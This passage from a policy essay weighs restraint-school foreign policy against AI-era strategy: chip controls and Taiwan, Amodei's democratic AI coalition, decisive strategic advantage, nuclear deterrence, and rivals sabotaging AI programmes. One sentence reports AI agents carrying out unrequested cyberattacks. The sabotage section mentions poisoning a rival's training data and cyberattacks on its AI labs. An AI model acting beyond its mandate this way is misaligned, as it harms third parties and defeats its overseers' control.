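McCallion's argument that China couldn't run the captured factories depends on Western countries keeping control of machines, software and materials that China can't replace. Critics of the chip controls say that Western countries lose this control by using it, because China then builds its own replacements. McCallion noticed that American restrictions were tightening and didn't object to them, so he doesn't contradict himself. But a restrainer who accepts both his paper and this criticism has a problem, because the more often Washington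 uses this control in peacetime, the less it would restrain China in a crisis.

Pham and Scholten, two political scientists who study trade and conflict, think the whole chip supply network deters China from invading Taiwan, but that TSMC alone would encourage an invasion. If Taiwan could make advanced chips without foreign help, China could seize the factories and run them. They argue that broad export controls have forced China to start replacing foreign parts, so it would lose less by invading. They recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

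A writer for CNAS (2023) started from a more hawkish position and reached a similar conclusion, that America should keep China dependent on its chips so that it can cut off the supply when it really needs to. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, considered restricting tools and subsystems instead of finished chips, so that China would have to keep importing chips, and weighed the drawbacks of doing so (*Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, 2023). Copeland's advice to sell the chips and withhold the Dutch machines is much the same.

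That would probably have been the best policy for restrainers in 2022, since it keeps China dependent without making it desperate. It is harder to carry out now because Beijing has been turning away American chips to protect its own industry, so a threat to stop selling them has little force. Chipmaking machines still give Washington leverage, because China has no substitute for ASML's best.

Pham and Scholten also disagree with McCallion and Kavanagh about American factories. They support some production in Arizona but fear that if the United States made all its own chips, it would care less about defending Taiwan, and China would notice. Kavanagh wants the factories built so that the United States will care less about defending Taiwan. But if China succeeds early in copying ASML's best machine and the American factories are late, China could stop needing Western machines while the United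 States still depends on Taiwan. Assessments that Pham and Scholten consider credible say China will have a working version no earlier than 2030, and Kavanagh's figure of about 30 percent for America's share of advanced chips is for 2032.

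## Why do restrainers reject a democratic coalition's bid for AI dominance?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures a commanding AI lead and then bargains from strength. To a restrainer, it looks like liberal hegemony with a new source of power. John Mearsheimer's *The Great Delusion* and Stephen Walt's *The Hell of Good Intentions*, both from 2018, make the fullest case against liberal hegemony. They came out six years before Amodei proposed the strategy, so most of what follows applies their general arguments to it. Those arguments fit well but not perfectly, partly because Amodei has kept revising the plan.

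### Four steps, revised three times

Amodei first described the strategy in October 2024, in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". It has four steps:

1. Democracies get ahead by securing the AI supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking machines away from their adversaries.
2. They use AI to gain military superiority.
3. They share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries, which in return support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.
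4. Their worst adversaries find themselves isolated and decide that they would do better to take the same bargain and stop competing.

Amodei compared the sharing of benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. He thought even a temporary lead might be enough, and he hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

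In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, his emphasis moved from winning adversaries over to containing them. He feared that the Chinese Communist Party could use "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI equal to a whole population of brilliant people, to make its rule permanent or to conquer other countries. He therefore opposed selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He also wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He thought that if the coalition became dominant in AI, it could contain autocracies and limit what they did with the technology.

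Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* featured the offer prominently again in June 2026. Coalition members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, agree on safety standards, and help each other with defence and with unemployment caused by AI. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, then less natural partners willing to meet the standards, and ideally, in the end, the whole world. This version is less strict about regime type, because an undemocratic government could join by changing how it uses AI.

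In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, a commentary for the French journal Le Grand Continent, points out that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel also says the measures Anthropic has adopted on its own are modest.

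Amodei still doesn't want China to lead. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?*, an essay on an education blog, that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, they can spend those months making their systems safer and end up level with China, or they can keep the lead and bargain from strength. They can't use the same months for both. Amodei proposes widening the gap with tighter chip controls, which makes the September plan depend on the part of the strategy that restrainers like least.

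### Does it matter who governs the country with the best AI?

Amodei and his colleagues treat a country's form of government as the best guide to what it would do with powerful AI. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, likewise told a House committee in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever the people building it wanted (Clark 2025). That claim is too strong, because several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and retrain, so users abroad can change much of what the developer put in.

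Amodei's version of the argument is better because it concerns what governments do with AI. Dictators now depend on police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei fears that AI could remove this limit on a dictator's power by reading everyone's messages and directing drones that never disobey. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of dangers because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

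Mearsheimer and Walt object to dividing the world into democracies and autocracies because, as realists, they think both compete for power in much the same way. Mearsheimer has also argued that democracies can't fully trust each other, since any of them might stop being democratic. Realists can add that the United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala in the 1950s. If they are right, Beijing has reason to fear an American AI lead however well Americans govern themselves.

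This objection addresses Amodei's fear of what China might do to other countries, but not his fear of what it might do to its own people. He argues that even a stable balance between AI powers could leave each autocracy free to repress its population forever, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and that this would be worth preventing even if nobody took over the world. He also raises the possibility that autocracy "is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. Realist theory is about how states treat each other, so it offers little guidance on how they treat their own people.

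A restrainer would probably answer that repression in China is terrible but isn't a threat that the United States should seek dominance to remove. Barry Posen's test for grand strategy requires anyone who links human rights to military power to demonstrate the link. Amodei does offer one. He thinks whoever leads may use AI to build better AI and pull further ahead, so a balance might not last. But if it did last, he and the restrainers could agree on every fact about China and still disagree about American policy, because he would count Chinese citizens' freedom as a reason to seek dominance and they wouldn't.

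The United States lived for forty years beside a Soviet Union it couldn't dominate, and most restrainers would prefer an uneasy balance with China to a contest to end that balance. The usual reply is that an authoritarian lead in AI would be worse than a democratic one. Anthropic made this case in a 2026 paper that describes two possible futures for 2028. It argues that the leading countries can shape the rules for AI and that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. Restrainers can accept that an American lead is better than a Chinese one, but they dispute that those are the only choices. Their preference for a balance is reasonable only if one is possible, which depends on how decisive an AI lead can be.

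Restrainers have a stronger argument about what the contest could do to the United States. Mearsheimer argues in *The Great Delusion* that a country that keeps trying to remake others ends up damaging liberty at home, and libertarian restrainers have long feared the powers that presidents acquire in wartime. *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine outside the restraint school, more harshly accuses Amodei of describing the terrible power of AI systems and then helping to give that power to the American military.

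Amodei shares much of this fear. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of dangers, and compares them to an immune system that can attack the body it protects. In his June essay, he proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, giving judges or a legal panel the power to switch such weapons off, and stopping the government from buying Americans' data in bulk to analyse it. He also says that coalition members must have safeguards of this kind. By his own account, American law doesn't yet provide them, so the United States would not currently qualify for the coalition it is supposed to lead. This suggests putting the safeguards in place before the military build-up, which restrainers could support. Amodei wants both quickly, and does not make the build-up conditional on the safeguards.

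### Would a rival settle for second place?

The last step of Amodei's 2024 plan requires China to give up competing. Mearsheimer's central claim in *The Great Delusion* is that a country can pursue liberal hegemony only while it has no serious rival. Once another great power appears, both countries have to worry about their own survival. The United States had no such rival after 1991, but China has since become one. On this reading, Amodei wants to use technology to bring back the conditions of the 1990s, and China would resist for the same reasons great powers usually do.

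Amodei writes in his own essay that he isn't confident nuclear weapons would protect a democracy from a country with much better AI, because that AI might locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. Chinese planners have the same reason to worry about an American lead, and their country has fewer warheads. This is a severe form of the security dilemma, since even a lead that the Americans intended purely as protection would put China's deterrent in doubt.

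The most dangerous time would probably be just before either side got far ahead. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. He compares an overwhelming American lead to a closing window. Bauschard isn't a restrainer, and he agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but restrainers make the same argument about this danger.

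Amodei's plan also fits what Quincy's Jake Werner calls exclusion, as distinct from competition, because Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive to be outside" the coalition and to keep the supply chain for its members. Werner drew that distinction in 2023 when writing about Biden's policies, not the entente. Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung, also at Quincy, have criticised a cruder version of the same ambition, Alex Karp's call for a permanent American advantage in military AI. Amodei's plan, unlike Karp's, offers the rival a way into the coalition.

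The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In the 1990s, the United States was far stronger than any other country, and no coalition formed to balance against it. Japan and West Germany accepted a junior place in an American-led order after 1945 and prospered. Other countries might therefore stop competing if the lead is large enough. But Japan and Germany had just lost a war and were under occupation, and Russia's economy was collapsing in the 1990s. China has less reason to give up than any of them had, because it has the world's second-largest economy and makes far more manufactured goods than the United States.

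Mearsheimer and Walt both think that American leaders underrate nationalism. People generally want their nation to govern itself, and may resist a foreign power even when they dislike their own rulers, as the United States discovered in Iraq. Amodei writes that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression and have no voice in what their government does. Even if he is right, they would not necessarily welcome foreign intelligence services working to weaken their government. Beijing could also easily present any such effort as proof that foreigners want to keep China down.

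Nationalism can also help the coalition. Poland and the Baltic states joined NATO largely to protect their independence from Russia, and some of China's neighbours might join an AI coalition for similar reasons. So nationalism is a strong reason to doubt that China would accept the bargain, but a weak one to doubt that other countries would.

Restrainers would see the coalition's growth as a problem as well as a success. One of the coalition's goals in Amodei's June essay is for members to defend each other with AI, and against adversaries' AI, by producing drones and cyberdefences together and sharing intelligence. Amodei doesn't propose a treaty that would oblige the United States to go to war. But the coalition is meant to grow until it includes as much of the world as possible, and the founders of the restraint school opposed permanent alliances. They would expect many new members to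 leave most of the cost to Washington. This objection follows more directly from restraint than any other, but none of the critics outside the school makes it central.

### Do other countries want an American AI stack?

The Trump administration has a different strategy for leading the world in AI. Its July 2025 action plan calls for exporting the American AI "stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that America should become the world's default supplier and sign up customers before China can offer a credible alternative. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* justifies the exports on the grounds that "the country with the largest ecosystem will win."

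Amodei thinks this badly misjudges what AI is. In January he said that selling AI chips to China to spread American technology was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. In June he called the approach a habit left over from the internet and telecommunications, and argued that AI would reshape all geopolitics, as nuclear weapons did. The two plans therefore differ most on China, which advocates of the stack can treat as a customer and Amodei treats as an adversary to be kept short of chips.

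Restrainers have less reason to object to the stack when it amounts to ordinary trade, since Defense Priorities and Cato's trade scholars both favour free trade. They would object if a sale also required the buyer to promise loyalty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that kind of sale, though with limits. It wants Washington to concentrate on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, where it expects demand for AI infrastructure to grow, and to help American companies offer data centres linked to public services such as healthcare. In return, the buyers would follow American export controls, secure their data centres, and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems.

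The expected demand gives some support to the reply that other countries want American technology, but they may not want the conditions attached to it. The New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* warns that the American plan assumes a dominance the United States no longer has, conflicts with other countries' own AI strategies, and gives allies a reason to build parallel ties with China. Phenomenal World more bluntly describes the export plan as a means to "grander imperial ambitions". Neither is a restrainer institution, but New Lines is close to Walt's view that other countries don't simply line up behind a stronger power, but take what is useful and keep their options open.

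American policy has made hedging more sensible. Brazil and Indonesia, both on Carnegie's list, came under Washington's new chip licence requirements in November 2026. Brazil's government would be unwise to remove all its Chinese equipment when the American rules change from one year to the next.

Leaving countries out also causes problems for the coalition. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* observes that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alignment, and that a closed group will struggle to get the verification and legitimacy it needs to manage such risks. Amodei had partly accepted this by January, when he named bioweapons as one area where even dictatorships might cooperate. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the whole approach fundamentally flawed and against American security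 interests, and reports that some people who favour it privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". If Chinese officials hear the same language, they will have trouble believing that the coalition is open to them.

### What would happen if the coalition made China an offer?

Suppose the coalition is well ahead and offers China a share of the benefits: new medicines, advanced models, and eventually chips. In return, China has to meet the standards in Amodei's June essay. It must test dangerous models, stop using AI for mass repression, and accept safeguards on how the state uses AI against its own citizens.

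China's leaders would find some of these conditions much harder to accept than others. Testing whether models can help someone make bioweapons protects China as well as everyone else. But giving up AI surveillance would take away a tool that the Communist Party uses to stay in power, so the party would see the coalition as asking it to risk its survival in exchange for medicine and software.

Suppose the benefits the coalition offers are worth 10 units to China's leaders, and they could get 4 by developing AI on their own. If they lose 2 units by meeting the safety conditions, accepting is worth 8 as long as the coalition keeps its promise. If the coalition might break its promise after China has met the conditions, China should accept only if it thinks the chance of getting the benefits is above 60 percent. If the political conditions raise the total loss to 7 units, accepting is worth at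 most 3, and China should refuse even if it trusts the coalition completely.

The same numbers also partly support the advocates of strength. If the coalition pulls so far ahead that China could get only 1 unit by itself, China should accept the safety conditions if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the coalition will deliver, and even the full set of conditions if it sees more than an 80 percent chance. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues more generally that extending the American lead would give more time to manage risks and increase American leverage.

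But a large lead also makes the coalition's promises harder to trust, because it loses little by breaking them when China can do little in response. After the reversals over the H20 chip, Beijing has little reason to be 80 percent sure that Washington will honor any offer. The restrainers' argument about subordination is strongest here, since China might refuse a generous offer to avoid depending on a rival's goodwill.

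The Chinese government has already done something like this on a small scale. It held up imports of H200 chips that its own companies wanted, giving up a real benefit in order to depend less on the United States. But Huawei made a usable substitute, so refusing the H200 was fairly easy. Any government would find it much harder to refuse a cure for a common cancer.

An older case also favours the restrainers. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime, and tested its own in 1949. The United States couldn't secure an agreement even with a monopoly, which no company or country has in AI today.

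Defenders of the coalition can reply that some leverage is still necessary. The rare-earth truce of 2025 happened because each government could hurt the other's industries. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib makes a similar argument about agreements to slow AI development. He says China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. Salib agrees with Amodei that pressure is needed, and with the restrainers that China will refuse a permanently inferior position.

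The offer would therefore have a better chance if the coalition asked for less. Limits on bioweapons and tests of dangerous models would leave the party in power and wouldn't require China to stop building its own AI. Restrainers could support this, and the coalition could offer it without being dominant if it had something China wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. But the smaller offer would leave the surveillance state in place, and ending that is one of the main reasons Amodei wants the coalition to lead.

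## Would restraint still make sense if AI gave one country a decisive lead?

Most restrainers want a balance with China, which is possible only if neither country can get so far ahead that the other can't resist it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, to take control of the world. If AI can give a country that much power, the restrainers' advice could be disastrous.

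Restraint makes sense partly because nuclear weapons make a major attack on the United States suicidal and two oceans make an invasion very hard. Power also tends to shift slowly between countries, so Washington can watch a rival grow and step in only if the rival's neighbours can't contain it. Superintelligence might change all of this. It could help an attacker find and destroy nuclear forces, or cripple a country through its computer networks from the other side of the world. It might also take a country from slightly ahead to far ahead within months.

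### The argument against restraint

The objection goes roughly as follows:

1. AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI.
2. The first country to reach that point will stay ahead of its rivals, and probably pull further away.
3. It can turn its lead into new weapons and defences before anyone catches up.
4. With these, it can destroy or block a rival's nuclear weapons.
5. A country that need not fear retaliation can impose its will on the others and stop them from ever catching up.
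6. Restrainers would wait for clear signs of danger before acting, and by then it would be too late.

Anyone who accepts all six claims has to conclude that the United States must get there first or make sure nobody does. A restrainer can't dismiss the argument just by having some doubt about each claim. Suppose the first claim has a 60 percent chance of being true, and each of the next four has a 60 percent chance if the ones before it are true. There is then about an 8 percent chance that some country will be able to dominate all the others, and governments spend heavily to guard against smaller dangers.

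Still, the argument supports a narrower policy than primacy. American troops in Germany or the Persian Gulf would do nothing to stop a Chinese superintelligence, so someone could accept the whole argument and still want to bring most of those troops home.

The Quincy Institute, the Cato Institute and Defense Priorities have published little on this argument. The best answers come from outside the restraint school, and restrainers would have to borrow them.

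### What would it mean to beat China?

In November 2025, Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment asked Colin Kahl what beating China in AI would involve. They distinguished contests to build the best models, spread AI through the economy, supply it to other countries, and adopt it in government and the armed forces. Kahl added a race to the bottom, which he thought both countries should avoid. He thought the United States was months ahead in building models and years ahead in chips, but that China was close behind or winning in almost every other contest. In 2024, for example, China installed about 300,000 industrial robots and the United States about 35,000.

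Neither man expected the competition to end. Kahl thought it infeasible and probably reckless to try to contain China until its government collapses, an idea he attributed to Matthew Pottinger. He wanted the United States to aim instead at staying in control of its own destiny.

Chivvis then said that most of what America could lose by falling behind was important but not catastrophic, while AI-assisted terrorism or an uncontrolled superintelligence could be. He asked whether that was a reason to go slowly. Kahl replied that competing less also carried a catastrophic risk, because China might attack Taiwan if America failed to deter it.

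Chivvis asked the right question for a restrainer, but he thought superintelligence was very far off. If it is close, and the first country to build it could dominate the rest, falling behind would be as catastrophic as anything on his list.

### How much depends on timing

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) applies the same assumption to chip controls. It cites a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article in which Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote that many decisions about the controls depend on whether AI progress speeds up towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". The Brookings paper argues that progress has levelled off, that making models bigger has "hit a wall", and that controls would mainly shut American companies out of the Chinese market.

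In a brief from early 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics compared a short forecast for the arrival of extremely powerful AI with a long one of ten years or more, but didn't choose between them. The short forecast came from Dario Amodei, who expected such AI by 2026 or 2027. On that forecast, controls are useful even if China copies the best American models, because China would still need chips to run them on a scale that could help its economy or army. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in the brief, guessed 2030 or a little later, which falls between the two forecasts.

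Brookings was wrong about the plateau. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They date the change to February 2026, the month Brookings published its article.

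Brookings had a point about the years before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports figures that show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But AI was still improving, because pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards for good answers, and it can improve a great deal without any change in its pretraining loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

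Brookings also expected no dramatic breakthroughs. But in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's tests show rapid gains in abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

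AI progress may not continue at the past year's pace. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from OpenAI making up for its own delay. Even then, anyone who recommends a policy on the grounds that superintelligence is far away now has to show that it is.

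Faster progress doesn't prove the case for racing, either. Brookings describes the strictest controls as based on a belief that delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first, which would give America a permanent advantage. Recent evidence makes it more likely that somebody will reach superintelligence soon, but it is little help in judging whether the advantage would be permanent.

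### How quickly do rivals catch up?

If other countries can copy each advance within a few months, nobody stays far ahead for long. The best evidence for this answer comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a proprietary model had first reached the leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, so the lag shrinks with each release and grows until the next. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

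Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks a model can handle, and cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Kahl guessed about six months for Chinese models in 2025.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, explicitly rejects the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in CFR's podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Graylin says that American companies spend over $1 trillion a year on AI and Chinese companies $50 billion to $80 billion, yet Chinese models score within 2 or 3 percent of American ones on standard tests. A food-delivery company trained one of those Chinese models on 50,000 Huawei chips. A 3 percent gap can be larger than it sounds, though, because the last few questions on a test are often the hardest.

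All these comparisons use models that companies have released. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI's data include an internal model well ahead of those it sells. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of better American ones. They couldn't do that with a model they had no access to. A government seeking a decisive lead would probably keep its best model secret, so its rivals might take much longer to catch up than they do now.

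Remler also objects to judging Chinese AI by how far it trails American AI, because a Chinese model that can carry out a serious cyberattack is dangerous even if American models are better. Remler wants Washington to do more about Chinese AI, but restrainers could use the same reasoning. China doesn't need the world's best AI to stay independent, only AI good enough to protect its nuclear forces and networks. The same would be true of the United States if China were ahead.

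### Inventing AI and putting it to use

A second answer is that countries gain power from using a technology widely, not from inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-researched case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding isn't a restrainer. He studies how general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, help some countries overtake others economically.

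In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in several of the newest industries, including chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine-based manufacturing through the American economy, made possible by training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, and Ding credits American businesses' wider adoption of computers. In both cases the benefits took decades to arrive.

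This helps the restrainers' case because it suggests that rivals have time to respond to a breakthrough and that the United States would gain more from training people at home than from holding China back. Ding has also found that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Graylin and Kahl would be less sure that this holds for AI, because Beijing is pushing it into as many industries as possible and China is far ahead in installing robots.

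Ding's history is a better guide to economic growth than to a decisive military lead. The countries he studied had to wait for enough people to learn how to use the new machines, while a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself. A military advantage might also need only a few users, since a weapons laboratory can use AI without waiting for every factory and hospital to adopt it.

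### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear arsenals would still limit what a country could do with an AI lead. They point to Russia, whose economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's. The United States still has little leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. In such disputes, the side more willing to run risks has the advantage, even if it is much weaker.

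The answer depends on whether the rival keeps a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a country could remove that ability: destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and the boats are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine sonar with measurements of the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and satellite images of faint wakes. But the attacker would need an enormous number of underwater drones, and the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine to mislead the attacker. The attacker would also have to find every boat at the same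 moment, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

China relies heavily on missile trucks as well as submarines, and the trucks pose the same problem. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's weapons with complete certainty. Doubt about that output would itself deter the president from attacking.

Their confidence has limits. American forces were good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, so a period of vulnerability is possible. Lalwani also concedes that a very fast jump in AI could change the conclusion.

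Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) without assuming far-fetched inventions. Pimpale argues that cost is the main reason nobody has built the means to disarm a nuclear power. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country with the missiles has the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to do the work of engineers and office staff, cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

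Pimpale also cites research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that missiles have become so accurate that an attacker could use small warheads with little fallout. Press co-wrote "Come Home, America", so one of the restraint school's founders has helped show that nuclear arsenals are more vulnerable to attack than they used to be.

But Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold saving. They come from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where production and launches account for 31 to 51 percent of spending. Even if AI did all the research and office work for free, the $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. To reach $1 million, AI would also have to cut production costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale does expect parts to get cheaper, and thinks savings would be larger in defence,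 where rules and paperwork add more to the price.

A bigger problem is that Pimpale assumes the rival's costs stay the same. A country six months behind would get the same savings six months later, long before anyone had put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. The danger Pimpale describes is therefore real only if the lead lasts for years.

AI may also strengthen defenders in ordinary wars. Kahl thinks drones and AI targeting tools have made it very hard for either army in Ukraine to take territory, and that the same tools could stop a Chinese landing on Taiwan. If he is right, oceans and straits would protect countries even better, and America's allies could do more to defend themselves. Cyberattacks are the exception, and Kahl says China has already planted malicious software in American infrastructure, probably for use in a war.

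### What could a country do with a six-month lead?

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 an American company builds an AI that can do the work of its best researchers, and a Chinese company does the same on 1 July. Suppose also that such an AI makes research four times as fast.

By July, the Americans have made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old speed. The Chinese company now speeds up too, and reaches the American July level at the end of December. It is still six months behind, but six months now represents four times as much progress as before. If a chip shortage means that its AI only doubles the speed of its research, it needs a year to make the same progress. It then reaches the American July level in July 2029, twelve months after the Americans, and falls further behind after that.

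So a lead grows if the follower can't speed up as much as the leader, which is the best argument for chip controls if advanced AI is expected soon. The example assumes that new discoveries don't get harder to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model of whether AI that improves AI could sustain the acceleration by itself.

To make the lead permanent, the American government would first have to keep China from stealing the model, which is mostly a matter of computer security and could be done quickly. Next it would need designs for new weapons and sensors. AI could work very fast on the parts that a computer can check, as Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a device for finding submarines has to be tested at sea. Graylin argues more generally that intelligence isn't the same as knowledge, and that new knowledge about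 the physical world takes experiments and time.

A government with a decisive lead in AI would still have to build what it had designed, which is the slowest part. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation until 2028, according to Pimpale. The Pentagon gave itself 18 to 24 months to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons under its Replicator programme. AI could shorten such schedules by improving designs and planning, but people would still have to build factories, make parts and launch rockets.

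Finally, all of it would have to work together the first time, against a country that was hiding its weapons and building more. Even a successful attack would leave China with people who knew how to build more weapons, so the United States would have to police a country of 1.4 billion people indefinitely.

Very little of this could be done in six months. The leader would have enough time only if it stopped the follower from catching up, and the quickest way to do that would be a cyberattack on the follower's AI companies, which requires no new factories. If the attack worked and could be repeated, it might stretch a six-month lead into several years, long enough to build the rest. This is the most serious gap in the restrainers' borrowed answers, which all assume that the follower is free to catch up.

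### Sabotage works in both directions

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would have every reason to strike before the United States gained a decisive lead in AI. He wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two businessmen who had long urged Washington to spend more on AI because of China. The three expect rivals to sabotage any country that bids for AI dominance, and think this threat could deter such bids much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

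Pimpale lists what a country in China's position might do. It could build more missiles, but it would lose that contest if the leader's costs were falling faster. It could disrupt the leader's supply of chips, put bad data into its training runs or sabotage them outright. It could also bomb data centres or kill researchers, but that would probably start a war. All of this would have to happen before the leader had trained an AI good enough to protect itself. Both countries might also keep their missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, years before either could carry out a disarming strike.

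This is a strong argument against an American bid for dominance, since the attempt could provoke the war it was meant to prevent. It is more awkward for restrainers if China makes the bid, because the United States would then have to find out what was happening inside Chinese laboratories and be ready to sabotage them. A restrainer could accept that without contradiction, because restraint allows force when the country's survival is at stake. But the evidence would be secret and uncertain, and the pressure to act early would be intense. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 under similar conditions, over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

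## Should Washington negotiate limits on AI with Beijing?

An agreement might ease the fears that could lead one country to sabotage the other's AI programme. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at summits in 2026 and set up regular talks, but these have not yet limited what either country may build. Restrainers at Defense Priorities and Quincy favour this kind of diplomacy. Some agreements would be easy to keep because neither side would gain much by cheating. A cap on training powerful models would be far harder to keep, since a country could gain a lot by cheating and inspectors might not notice.

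### What the summits produced

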